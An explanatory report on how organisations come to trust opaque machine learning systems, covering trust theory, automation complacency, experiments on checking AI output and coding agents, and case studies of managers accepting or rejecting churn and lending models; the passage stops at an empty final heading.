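# Organisational trust in opaque machine learning systems among operators, managers and investors

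## What does it mean for an organisation to trust a system it cannot explain?

An organisation, such as a bank or hospital, trusts an opaque machine learning system when it is willing to risk harm from the system because it expects it to perform well. A system is opaque when the people relying on it can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it turns one into the other. Research on this kind of trust draws on management studies of trust between colleagues, on engineering psychology, which has long studied how pilots and plant operators treat automatic controls, and on newer work about machine learning itself.

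Businesses commonly use systems they cannot fully explain. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% already used AI. Among firms using AI or planning to, 46% reported only a "partial understanding" of the technology they used and 34% a complete one. These answers are self-reported, and a firm that reports complete understanding may mean that it knows what its models are for and how they were built, not that it can trace how a model reached a decision. The Bank attributed the lack of understanding largely to models bought from outside suppliers. By the regulators' next survey, third-party AI had reached 53% of high-materiality systems, which are those with a large effect on a firm's decisions, customers or solvency (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality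 systems at UK financial firms*).

### How developers train a model, and why it holds no readable reasons

A bank might use a model to estimate the probability that a loan applicant will fail to repay. Its developers start with records of past loans, each listing perhaps thirty facts about the borrower (such as income, existing debts and years in the same job) and whether the borrower repaid. The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the thirty facts into a probability.

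At first the weights are more or less random, and so are the estimates. A training program compares the estimates with what the borrowers did and adds up the error. For each weight, it works out whether a small increase or decrease would reduce the error, and moves the weight that way. Each weight *w* becomes *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where *L* is the total error and η is a small step size. The program repeats this many thousands of times, until further changes bring little improvement. The developers then test the model on past loans they kept out of the training.

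In the simplest kind of model, each fact about an applicant has one weight. A credit officer can read the weights directly, and a large weight on existing debt means that debt counts heavily for every applicant. A neural network puts layers of intermediate sums between the facts and the answer. Each unit in a layer adds up everything in the previous layer using its own set of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. A modest network with thirty inputs and two layers of 200 units has about 46,000 weights, and no single weight represents income. The effect of an extra £1,000 of income on the score depends on the other twenty-nine facts, so it differs from one applicant to the next.

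A model like this is hard to explain even though nobody has hidden its reasons. The training program adjusted the weights to reduce error, and they didn't have to match any consideration that a credit officer would recognise. The bank can therefore print out every calculation behind a refusal and still be unable to tell the customer why it refused. Other types of model can be just as hard to explain as neural networks. The most common type in the 2024 survey, with 32% of reported uses, was gradient boosting, which adds together a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. A person can read any one of these trees but can hardly follow the combined effect of several hundred.

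### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), distinguished three reasons why an algorithm may be opaque, and they call for different remedies.

The simplest kind of opacity is secrecy. A credit-scoring company, for example, keeps its formula confidential, partly to protect it from competitors and partly to stop applicants from gaming it. Disclosing the formula would end this kind of opacity. Alternatively, a regulator could inspect it in private.

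A system can be opaque to people who lack technical skill even when nothing about it is secret. A branch loan officer who is given the complete code of the lending model will learn very little from it, because reading code is a specialist's skill. Training helps, as does hiring people who can read the code for everyone else.

Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the scale and complexity of the models. One of her examples is a neural network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might explain a figure 8 as two closed loops, one above the other, but the network's weights do not correspond to loops or strokes. Publishing the weights would not help, and neither would a course in statistics, since the engineers who built the network have much the same difficulty interpreting them as everyone else. An organisation can avoid this opacity by choosing a simpler model, though it may be less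 accurate. Otherwise it has to study the complex model from outside.

In practice, these three obstacles to understanding combine. A bank that buys its lending model first faces the supplier's secrecy, then the limits of its own staff's expertise, and only then the model's complexity. This fits the survey's finding that understanding was weakest for bought models. It also means that some of what firms describe as not understanding AI results from their contracts and recruitment, which they could change. The Bank of England found that 64% of AI uses in risk and compliance departments came from third parties, although those departments exist in part to check on the rest of the firm.

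### Trust in a model and trust in its makers

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) provides the most widely used definition of trust in management research: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The truster must know that something is at stake. The paper also distinguishes trust from predictability. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees withhold it because they can predict his reaction. Similarly, a lending model that reliably misjudges self-employed applicants is predictable but doesn't deserve trust on their applications.

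Mayer and colleagues gave three grounds for judging someone trustworthy. Ability is competence within a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do the truster good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. The three can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. For example, a well-meaning mentor who does not know the company can still damage a career.

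Of these, ability transfers easily to a model. The lending model can be good or bad at ranking borrowers, and its competence, like a person's, is limited to a domain, so a good record on credit cards is weak evidence about mortgages. Benevolence does not transfer, because the model has no wishes about the bank or its customers. The bank can ask whether the developers or the supplier are benevolent, but a supplier's interest in the bank's welfare is hard to separate from the profit motive, which the definition excludes. Integrity transfers only partly. A model applies the same formula to everyone, which looks like principle, but Mayer and colleagues pointed out that consistency is not enough, since a person may be consistently selfish. If the lending model leaves out an applicant's ethnicity and the postcodes that would stand in for it, that is because people decided to exclude them and checked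 the result.

The 1995 definition covers only a party whom the truster sees as acting "with volition". Read strictly, it means that people can trust a model's makers but only depend on the model itself. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people use automatic systems, defined trust more broadly, as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See accepted that automation has no intentions, but argued that it embodies those of its designers, and that people start to attribute motives to it as it takes on human features such as speech. Their definition is the practical one for organisations, where staff do speak of trusting or distrusting a model, but two of the three grounds for trust still mostly concern people.

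People trust machines and colleagues differently. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some handed it to an automatic controller, others to what they believed was a second operator but was really the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when participants knew they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a colleague, delegation depended on how they thought others saw them. One explanation is that people feel solely responsible when they work with a machine, while colleagues share responsibility.

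### Trust, reliance and calibration

Reliance is acting on a system's output. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. In their account, workload, self-confidence and the surrounding rules affect whether trust leads to reliance, so either can occur without the other.

Suppose a loan officer thinks the lending model is poor, but her bank demands a written justification for each override and counts the overrides. She follows the score on nearly every application, so anyone reading the usage log would think she trusts the model. Mayer and colleagues described the same behaviour between people: control mechanisms, or simply a lack of alternatives, can make people cooperate with someone they do not trust. An officer at another branch trusts the model but never relies on it, because he handles only loans so large that bank policy sends them to a committee. Lee and See's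 own examples of trust without reliance involve time pressure, as when an operator has no time to switch the automation on.

The distinction affects what counts as evidence. In *Whether to trust*, Frame, Coulthard and colleagues (2024) separate the trust people declare in surveys, the trust they demonstrate by acting on a recommendation, and the trust the system turns out to have deserved, judged by results. They prefer to measure action because survey answers miss motives that people do not notice or do not want to admit. That is reasonable for their study, in which volunteers chose whether to follow a sleep-improvement system's advice. It is riskier inside a firm, because following advice demonstrates trust only when people are free to ignore it, and employees often are not.

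Trust is well founded, or calibrated, when it rises and falls with the system's reliability. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do, which leads to misuse. Their examples include the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene while a faulty automated navigation system took it off course and aground. Distrust falls short of what the system can do and leads to disuse, as when paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

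Resolution and specificity are two finer measures of trust. Resolution is how much a person's trust differs between better and worse systems. Specificity is how closely that trust follows differences between a system's functions and changes over time. A loan officer with high specificity would accept a credit model's scores for salaried applicants, look harder at its scores for the self-employed, and grow more careful when interest rates jump. Trust can match a model's quality at a single moment by luck. For example, someone who trusts a good model because the screen looks professional will go on trusting it after it has deteriorated.

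### Performance, process and purpose

People need information to calibrate their trust, and Lee and See divide it into three kinds, which they match to the three grounds of trust in Mayer and colleagues. Performance is what the system does, now and in the past, and corresponds to ability. Process is how the system works, in particular whether its methods suit the situation, and corresponds to integrity. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended, and corresponds to benevolence. For the lending model, performance is the default rate among the borrowers it approved, process is how it weighs one applicant's debts against another's income, and purpose includes whether the supplier designed it for this kind of lending or for something else, such as car loans.

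Opacity removes most, but not all, of the information about process. The bank can still know which facts go into the model, which loans it learned from and what error the training program was reducing. Frame and colleagues argue that even large amounts of data can be understandable. Firms also use tools that estimate how much each input contributed to an output, and 81% of the AI users in the 2024 survey had some such method. But Frame and colleagues observe that these tools list the factors behind a conclusion after the event, without giving the reasoning that connected them.

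They also argue that a model that outperforms experts must reason differently from them, because it has found relationships the experts did not know about. Trust can then only be extrinsic, based on tests and outside assurance rather than on following the model's reasoning. "Must" is too strong, because a model may beat credit officers merely by weighing the familiar considerations more evenly than tired people do at the end of a day. However, the bank usually cannot tell which of these has happened, so it still depends on outside assurance.

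The loss matters because the three kinds of information support one another. Someone who knows how a system works can estimate how it will perform in untried conditions. If the lending model learned from ten years of low interest rates, its record cannot show whether it relies on a pattern that higher rates would break, but an account of its process could. Lee and See report that trust tends to be robust when it has several bases and can be volatile when it has only one. An organisation using an opaque model has only the record and its opinion of the people responsible, although some philosophers hold that a good enough record is sufficient.

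### Operator, manager and investor

How much of that evidence a person has depends on their role. An operator, such as the loan officer using the lending model, runs the system or acts on its output day by day. A manager, such as the bank's head of credit, decides whether to use it and answers for the results. An investor, such as a shareholder, risks money on the system or on the company that runs it.

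| | Sees | Stands to lose | Can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (loan officer) | Single applications, their scores, perhaps a list of main factors | Standing with customers; blame for a bad override | Whether the facts entered are right; whether a score looks odd for the person across the desk |
| Manager (head of credit) | Default rates by score band, override counts, test reports | Position and bonus; a penalty from the regulator | Results against the previous model; an outside test, if the manager orders one |
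| Investor (shareholder) | Published accounts, loan losses, what executives say about the model | The money invested | Total losses against those of other banks |

Although the loan officer works most closely with the model's decisions, they are the worst placed to learn from them. A loan may take years to go bad, by which time someone else is handling the account, and the bank never learns whether it was right to refuse an applicant.

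The manager sees results in bulk, but in summaries that often leave out other people's doubts. Organisation theorists call this uncertainty absorption. The Bank of England found that 88% of firms using AI monitored accuracy and related measures, and 72% monitored robustness and stability. The manager is also harder to identify than the table suggests. Most firms named at least three people or bodies as accountable for AI uses. Executive leadership was named by 72% of firms, developers and data scientists by 64%, and the business departments using the system by 57%.

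Shareholders can hardly judge the model separately, because the bank's accounts combine the effects of its errors with those of unemployment, interest rates and the bank's appetite for risk. A shareholder who suspects the model is faulty can do little except question the executives or sell. Shareholders therefore trust the ability and integrity of those executives, who may themselves be trusting a supplier.

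## How do operators come to trust a model they cannot explain?

Operators mostly come to trust an opaque model by using it. A loan officer with a new credit model, or a programmer with a new coding agent (an AI system that writes and changes software on its own), begins by checking nearly everything it produces. If the outputs keep being right, the checks get shorter and less frequent. Eventually the operator looks closely only when something seems wrong, such as a failed test or a score that does not fit the customer.

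For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, and several described parts of this sequence. One had examined the system's work at first, but said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another did not go through much of a coding agent's work "unless it is not working". A third started verifying again after an AI cited an article that did not exist. People checked important work more carefully and skipped checks when they were rushing. Some knew that they had stopped checking, while others realised it only afterwards. We cannot tell from twelve people's recollections how common any of this is.

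Psychologists call this reduced checking "automation complacency". *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes it as a general expectation that the technology will work, held without knowledge of whether it will. The review also notes that as automation becomes more robust, people become less aware of the situation and less likely to take over when needed. Some reduction in checking is sensible, because an operator who checked the thousandth output as carefully as the first would lose much of the system's benefit. It becomes a mistake when operators check less than the system's reliability and the stakes warrant.

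### Why rare errors are harder to notice

Checking a model's work takes as long when errors are rare as when they are common. If a proper review of a coding agent's work takes five minutes per task and one task in 20 contains a defect, the programmer spends 100 minutes reviewing for each defect present. If the agent improves until one task in 200 contains a defect, that rises to nearly 17 hours. Unless a missed defect would be very expensive, most people will spend the time on other work.

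When errors are rare, people also miss more of the ones they do look at. Signal detection theory, which Green and Swets set out in 1966, explains why. Some wrong outputs look fine and some right ones look suspicious, so a reviewer has to decide how suspicious an output must look before rejecting it. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, and suppose a missed error is as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer then does best by rejecting an output only if its appearance is at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely for a wrong output as for a right one. When half the outputs are wrong, this ratio is 1. When one in 100 is wrong, it is 99, so a reviewer who follows this rule rejects only glaring errors.

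Reviewers can catch a much smaller share of errors when errors are rare, even if their skill stays the same. Suppose wrong outputs look, on average, two standard deviations more suspicious to a reviewer than right ones, and suspicion is normally distributed in both cases. The reviewer will catch 84% of errors when half of all outputs are wrong, 46% when a tenth are wrong and 10% when one in 100 is wrong. Higher stakes can offset this effect. If a missed error were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the reviewer should catch 84% even in the last case. But the reviewer would then have to keep raising many false alarms about a system that is nearly always right, and few people enjoy doing that.

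Real reviewers also get tired and bored. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people who monitor for rare signals detect fewer of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. Operators of highly reliable automation likewise monitor it less as its failure rate drops.

An operator who checks a model less often sees fewer of its errors, which makes it appear more reliable. If a model is wrong in five cases out of 100 and the operator spots 60% of the errors in the cases they check, they will see three errors when they check every case and may conclude that the model is 97% reliable. If they check one case in five, they will see, on average, 0.6 errors for every 100 cases the model handles, and it will appear to be 99.4% reliable. The model has not improved, but the operator now has what looks like good evidence for checking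 even less.

### Usage data from a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how supervision changes in ordinary use, based on records from Claude Code, the coding agent the company sells. By default the agent asks permission for each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

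Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out, so better models alone probably do not explain it. Anthropic suggests that heavy users were building up trust, giving the agent more ambitious tasks, or both, while the product improved.

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how users supervise the agent. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run, watch, and step in when it goes wrong, and they may be better at recognising when that happens. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude, the model behind the agent, judged which tasks had succeeded.

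The same figures could also reflect growing complacency. Someone who has switched off permission requests can control the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions would probably rise even if they supervised it less overall. Many interruptions have nothing to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases, but in 17% the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that default settings push new users towards approving each step.

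The experienced users may also have differed from newer users to begin with. The sample covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. Such frequent users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, while people who were disappointed with it may have stopped using it.

Data on errors would distinguish the two interpretations, but the study counted only approvals and interruptions. If experienced users are directing their supervision better, they should interrupt mostly when the agent is going wrong, and fewer defects should survive into finished software. If they are growing complacent, they will interrupt more without catching more errors, and defects with no outward sign will slip through. Testing this would mean following the same users over time, on tasks of similar difficulty,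 and recording the errors that nobody noticed, which is simplest if researchers plant the errors themselves.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the reassuring interpretation of its findings. It recommends against rules requiring a human to approve every action, which would make its product slower to use. Less reassuringly, it also found that among customers who build on its models directly, a human was involved in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic points out that approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds, but errors in complex work are also the hardest to spot afterwards. A later Anthropic study reported that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with it, so a considerable amount of work is at stake.

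### Experiments on complacency

Researchers can control how often a system is wrong in an experiment, but not when they study usage records. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an influential experiment by Dell'Acqua from before the spread of coding agents, started from a mathematical model of a recruiter's incentives. The recruiter uses an AI's signal about a candidate to work out the probability that the candidate is good. Studying the application properly takes effort *C* and, in the model, guarantees the right decision. Following the AI takes no effort but may lead to the wrong decision. The recruiter therefore studies the application only when the probability lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, they will study the application of a candidate who is 70% likely to be good, but accept one who is 95% likely to be good without studying the application.

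A more accurate AI leaves fewer candidates in the doubtful middle range, so the recruiter studies fewer of them. The combined accuracy of recruiter and AI is perfect if the AI is useless, because the recruiter then studies everyone, or if the AI never errs. It is lower in between, so improving a mediocre AI can make the decisions worse.

To test this, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each of them to pick the candidates who were good at maths from 44 applications for a software job. Dell'Acqua could mark their answers because the applications came from an international skills survey that included maths scores. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter an AI that was almost always right, one that was right 85% of the time, one that was right 75% of the time, or no AI. The recruiters knew which kind they had. They practised on four applications alone and eight with the AI,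 all with feedback, then judged the remaining 32 without feedback. The results below are approximate and adjust for differences between the recruiters.

| AI assistance | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% |
| Right 75% of the time | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| Right 85% of the time | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Almost always right | 85% | 19 | 85% |

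The evidence on effort is fairly strong. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with no AI, while those with the 85% AI spent slightly less time than the unaided group. The evidence that better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The gap between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the weaker AI scored only about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale that also took their confidence into account, a difference at the edge of statistical significance.

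Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, drew nearly the opposite lesson. Recruiters given the 85% accurate AI would have scored 85% if they had always followed it, but their interventions lowered this to 74%. Besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions said that the better AI had been performing "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the weaker one had been performing "well" and made "some". Collins suspects that any effect came from this wording. His first point also undermines the mathematical model, in which effort guarantees the right answer. Unaided recruiters were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so paying attention was worth far less than the model assumes. The experiment shows that people work less alongside a system they believe is good, but this does harm only if their work would have improved the results.

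People also check less when correcting an error is inconvenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and also when they viewed AI more favourably.

Dissanayake and colleagues ran an experiment with errors planted in a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short tasks with the agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it contained a defect that made an automatic test fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. The researchers had warned all participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

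Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better sign of whether they had caught the defect. Tasks on which they fixed it took 10.8 minutes on average, against 5.8 when they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair. They also spent a larger share of that time not typing, which may mean they were reading and thinking. Four of the six tasks contained some defect, so participants had far more reason for suspicion than a programmer whose agent is usually right, but little depended on the code they were checking.

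Python beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents, however, was not related to catching defects. This counts somewhat against the idea that practice with agents teaches people when to step in, but 36 people are too few to rule it out, and they rated their own experience.

A visible failure seemed to restore attention only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a task with a failed test, but only one of the 11 that came after one further task with correct code. The second figure comes from only six people, however, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Learning about the silent defects may have had a more lasting effect. After three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their solutions had performed, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28%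 in the first round to 51% in the second. Practice may account for some of this. Few workplaces provide such feedback, because somebody would first have to find the errors that the operator missed.

### Traders whose models devise their own strategies

Traders often cannot tell whether a model was wrong, even afterwards, whereas a programming task has a right answer. In *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), the sociologist Christian Borch describes trading firms that have moved from strategies written by people to models that generate the strategies themselves. He calls these models trading automatons, semi-independent systems that learn from markets and act on their own, and finds that they are becoming opaque even to their designers. The book draws on more than a decade of fieldwork, including over 200 interviews according to the University of Copenhagen, where Borch is a professor.

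Trading profits and losses arrive quickly, but they are noisy. A strategy that makes money on 52 days out of 100 loses money on the other 48, so a bad week is weak evidence that it has stopped working. The patterns also shift. In *The absorption and multiplication of uncertainty in machine‐learning‐driven finance* (Hansen and Borch, 2021), a director at a large British hedge fund says that financial data, unlike the images used in face recognition, have "a lot of spurious stuff" behind them and change very quickly. Checking a model only when something looks wrong is a poor rule if a sound model and a broken one can produce similar results for weeks.

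Many traders never come to rely on a model they cannot explain. Hansen and Borch drew on 182 interviews in finance, 45 of them with people who used machine learning, and found that outside a small number of committed firms, traders and portfolio managers tended to be uncomfortable with models they could not follow. A specialist at an American hedge fund said such people "would never put money on something they do not understand". He thought this reasonable, because someone who does not know how a model works cannot foresee what it will do in a crisis. The traders who do run opaque models are therefore not typical, since they work at firms that had accepted opacity before the model had a track record.

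Operators who use models they cannot explain look for other ways to get to know them. Borch and Min (2022), in *Toward a Sociology of Machine Learning Explainability*, studied one firm's attempts to explain its neural network's predictions, and compared the relationship between people and the model to companionship between species. Svetlova and Arnoldi (2026) interviewed 22 finance professionals for *The end of theory?* and found people making up explanations afterwards for correlations they could not account for. One interviewee said that with a data-driven analysis, people "can take whatever economic intuition story they want from the results". Such a story may make a model feel familiar, and so easier to trust, without adding evidence that it works.

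Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees also worried about drift, the loss of accuracy as new data diverge from the data the model learned from. Firms run formal tests for it, but one interviewee said it can happen very fast and is often difficult to catch early enough to step in. Staff then fall back on historical data and experience. A developer of trading software remarked, with some sarcasm, that if an AI product complied with regulations, traders would have an excuse to rely on it heavily. They would then be relying on someone else's approval, having learned little from the model's behaviour.

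### Rising use and falling trust among developers

Surveys of programmers suggest that people can use a system more while trusting it less. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed more than 49,000 people for *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025). About 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the share who distrusted the tools' accuracy rose from 31% to 46% over the same year.

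Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 37% of respondents to an April 2026 survey used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025. The figure was 40% among developers and 50% among senior executives. Overall, the article found that agents remain "mostly monitored" at work. Our World in Data notes that respondents to Stack Overflow's surveys are not a random sample, because frequent visitors to the site are more likely to see the surveys. Some of the increase may therefore reflect a change in who answered.

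People can reasonably distrust a tool they use heavily. A programmer who thinks an agent is often wrong may still save time with it if testing its code is quicker than writing the code. Wider use also exposes more people to errors, and some employers require staff to use AI. The finding that people monitor their agents is harder to interpret because respondents were describing their own behaviour, and participants in the experiment with planted defects were also confident about code they had not checked well enough.

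### When operators ignore a model that is right

Distrust can do as much harm as complacency. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters given the near-perfect AI had read that it was right more than 99% of the time and had tried it on eight cases with feedback. They could have scored almost 100% by following it, but they overruled it in about 15% of cases and scored 85%. Recruiters who considered themselves experienced gained 11 percentage points from this AI, while the others gained 17. Their habit of thinking for themselves helped somewhat when the AI was often wrong but lowered their scores when it was right.

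People also lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human being after watching both make the same mistake, as *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) summarises the work of Dietvorst and colleagues, who called this algorithm aversion. The finding can be reconciled with the research on complacency if the trust people develop by using a system depends on how many errors they see, rather than how many it makes. An agent whose code crashes will quickly lose its user's trust, while one that makes just as many errors may keep it if its code runs smoothly but gives wrong answers.

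False alarms are another common reason people ignore a system, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes in its summary of research on automation. They are hard to avoid when the event to be detected is rare. Hansen and Borch describe a large European bank that built a neural network to spot abnormal trading by its clients, for instance when a client's trading program malfunctions. When the model flags something, staff phone the client and ask whether the change was deliberate. The bank handled eight to ten million transactions a day. If the model wrongly flagged even one in 100,000, staff would make 80 to 100 needless calls a day. They would soon start to assume that each new alarm was false, which would nearly always be true, and would dismiss the genuine ones too.

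Operators sometimes have information that the model lacks. Svetlova and Arnoldi's interviewees gave the example of a key executive who is about to leave a company, which a model trained on past data cannot take into account when valuing the company. Overruling the model is then good judgement, even if its valuation later proves right by luck, but in the usage log it looks the same as an override made out of stubbornness.

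A bank can judge whether an officer was right to trust or overrule a lending model only from how the loans turn out, and it has no such results for the applicants it refused. Too much trust in the model will eventually show up as bad loans, but an officer who overrules it and wrongly refuses good applicants may go on doing so for years.

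## How do managers decide whether to accept a model nobody can explain?

Managers usually have to accept or reject a model before it has a track record in their own organisation. A loan officer can learn from hundreds of scores, but the head of credit may have only a presentation and a test result. In fieldwork on these decisions, the test result often mattered less to managers than whether the model fitted what they already believed and how much harm they thought a wrong answer would do.

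*Trust in Data Science* (Passi and Jackson, 2018) follows two such decisions at a large American e-commerce and media company. Passi worked there as a data scientist for six months in 2017, and the staff knew that he was also studying them. He and Jackson drew on more than 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, project managers and executives.

### A churn model that was usually wrong

One of the company's subsidiaries sold online customer-management services to thousands of businesses, such as dentists and vets, and wanted to predict churn, meaning which of them were about to cancel. The data scientists built two models. One was trained on two years of records of what each customer subscribed to, and about 20% of the customers it flagged did cancel. The other was trained on what customers did on the platform, and about 30% of those it flagged cancelled. The team called these figures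 accuracy, but statisticians call this measure precision.

Whether 30% is a poor score depends on how many customers cancel anyway. A list on which 30% cancel is ten times better than picking names at random if 3% of all customers cancel, but hardly worth having if 25% do. Precision also doesn't measure how many cancelling customers the model failed to flag, and the subsidiary's chief technology officer cared most about those customers. His staff contacted about 2,700 customers a month, and he said he would be delighted if that group contained all of, say, 500 who might leave. Such a list would have a precision of 18.5%, lower than either model's. The data scientists had instead tuned their models to avoid flagging contented customers.

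The scores never improved, but the team became less disappointed with them. Its project manager argued that human behaviour is partly random and that even poor results gave the business more information than it already had. The team had at first labelled each customer as likely or unlikely to cancel, which drew attention to the incorrect labels. It switched to a list of customers ranked by probability of cancelling, which the director of data science explained would "deemphasize the 30%". A ranked list is more useful to staff who can phone only some customers, but it also makes the errors less obvious.

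One of the subsidiary's business analysts had expected performance figures of 80% or 90% and later said that the real ones had shattered his expectations. Yet when the data scientists presented the results, he and another analyst called them useful within minutes. Performance figures came up only once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody looked at individual customer accounts. A list of the factors with the most weight in the models, such as whether a customer had enabled email, persuaded the analysts. The director asked whether the factors matched their gut feeling. "Definitely!" one of them replied. "These are things we already focus on." They agreed to try the results in a pilot.

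Agreement with experience is some evidence for a model. The analysts would have been right to worry if the most important factor had been the customer's account number. But the list showed only which facts the models used, and a much worse model could have produced the same list. The test was also hard to fail. When one analyst asked why a factor he considered important was missing from the top ten, the project manager answered that the business might already be acting on it so well that it no longer predicted who would leave. That can happen, but if familiar factors count as confirmation and missing ones as discoveries, no list can be evidence against the model.

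On another project at the same company, Passi and Jackson also saw business staff reject a model because its results completely matched their existing views and so gave them "no new information".

Some developers have found managers' intuition difficult to work with. For *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech*, Hopkins and Booth (2021) interviewed 17 people, mostly at start-ups, four of whom regarded strong intuition among leaders or clients as a warning sign. Managers at one shopping company were convinced that users moved from wedding dresses to honeymoons and then to products for children. The machine learning team could not find this sequence in the data, which disappointed the managers. The interviewee who described the case suspected that the sequence was less common than the managers supposed, but the team lacked the labelled data to check. The head of analytics at a property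 company said that some colleagues "don't want anything to do with those analytics" when the numbers contradict a story they have in mind.

### A lending model that never got a pilot

Another subsidiary in Passi and Jackson's study sold lenders and car dealers the details of people who wanted a car loan but had a poor or short credit history. It wanted to predict which of these people a lender would finance. Its analysts believed that lenders were very likely to approve anyone with a credit score over 500, so the data scientist's task became predicting who scored above 500.

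He had credit information for only about 100,000 people out of a million, and it came as ranges. People in the 476 to 525 range could be on either side of 500. He tried several ways of handling them, but all of them lowered the model's accuracy, and he eventually deleted these people from the data. His neural network was then right about 76% of the people it placed above 500.

Deleting the borderline cases made the task easier than it would be in use, when the company would not know people's credit scores and so could not leave out the borderline ones. If a fifth of the people the network placed above 500 were borderline, and it was right about half of those, the overall figure would fall to about 71%. A credit score above 500 was also only a stand-in for a lender's approval.

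The business team had other objections. Its project manager recalled a presentation with a short note giving the numbers and the technique, as though the only question was "do you like these numbers?" The team did not like the numbers, soon felt overwhelmed by the formulas, and wanted to know how the network reached its conclusions. The data scientist could not tell them and thought it was "not that important", since people act on stock market charts without knowing how those work. The business team refused even to run a pilot.

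These two projects can't show whether explanation counted for more than accuracy. A model at 30% got a pilot and one at 76% did not, but the scores come from different tasks, and neither means much without knowing how well guessing would have done. Different people judged the two models, and those judging the lending model disliked its score as well as its opacity. Passi and Jackson consider the two projects typical of many they saw, though all of them were at one company.

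### Implicit trust with explicit verification

The director of data science could not explain the model's outputs, so he proposed starting with "implicit trust" in them, followed by "explicit verification" in a pilot. If the pilot went badly, he would call the model a failure. He was willing to describe the type of algorithm, its strengths and weaknesses, and how the team had tested it. One such test is tenfold validation, in which developers divide past data into ten parts, train the model on nine, test it on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested it on every part. But he could not tell a manager why one customer scored 0.9 and another 0.84.

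The offer of a pilot was fair, because managers can judge the result without following the model's reasoning. It also requires less trust than the word "implicit" suggests. The subsidiary could have sent some dealers people chosen by the model and other dealers people chosen in the usual way, then compared how many got loans. It risked at most some staff time and the goodwill of a few dealers. By refusing, the business team turned down evidence that would have made the missing explanation matter less. In the team's defence, a company cannot pilot every model its data scientists propose, and a few good months do not show how a model will behave when lending conditions change.

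Some of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees were satisfied with a quicker check, which was to feed a model examples and look at the output. The shopping company needed such checks after it set its recommendation model to maximise clicks and the model began to recommend blurred pictures and "weird" content. People can easily spot a blurred picture this way, but they are much less likely to notice a wrong answer that looks normal.

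Interviewees also tolerated opaque models where they expected little harm, which is sensible if they consider the harm to everyone affected. An executive at a medical diagnostics start-up considered its model's errors low-risk because a bad outcome meant a "$300 procedure instead of a $50-60 procedure", though Hopkins and Booth point out that the patient might disagree.

### The fund that rejected its best model

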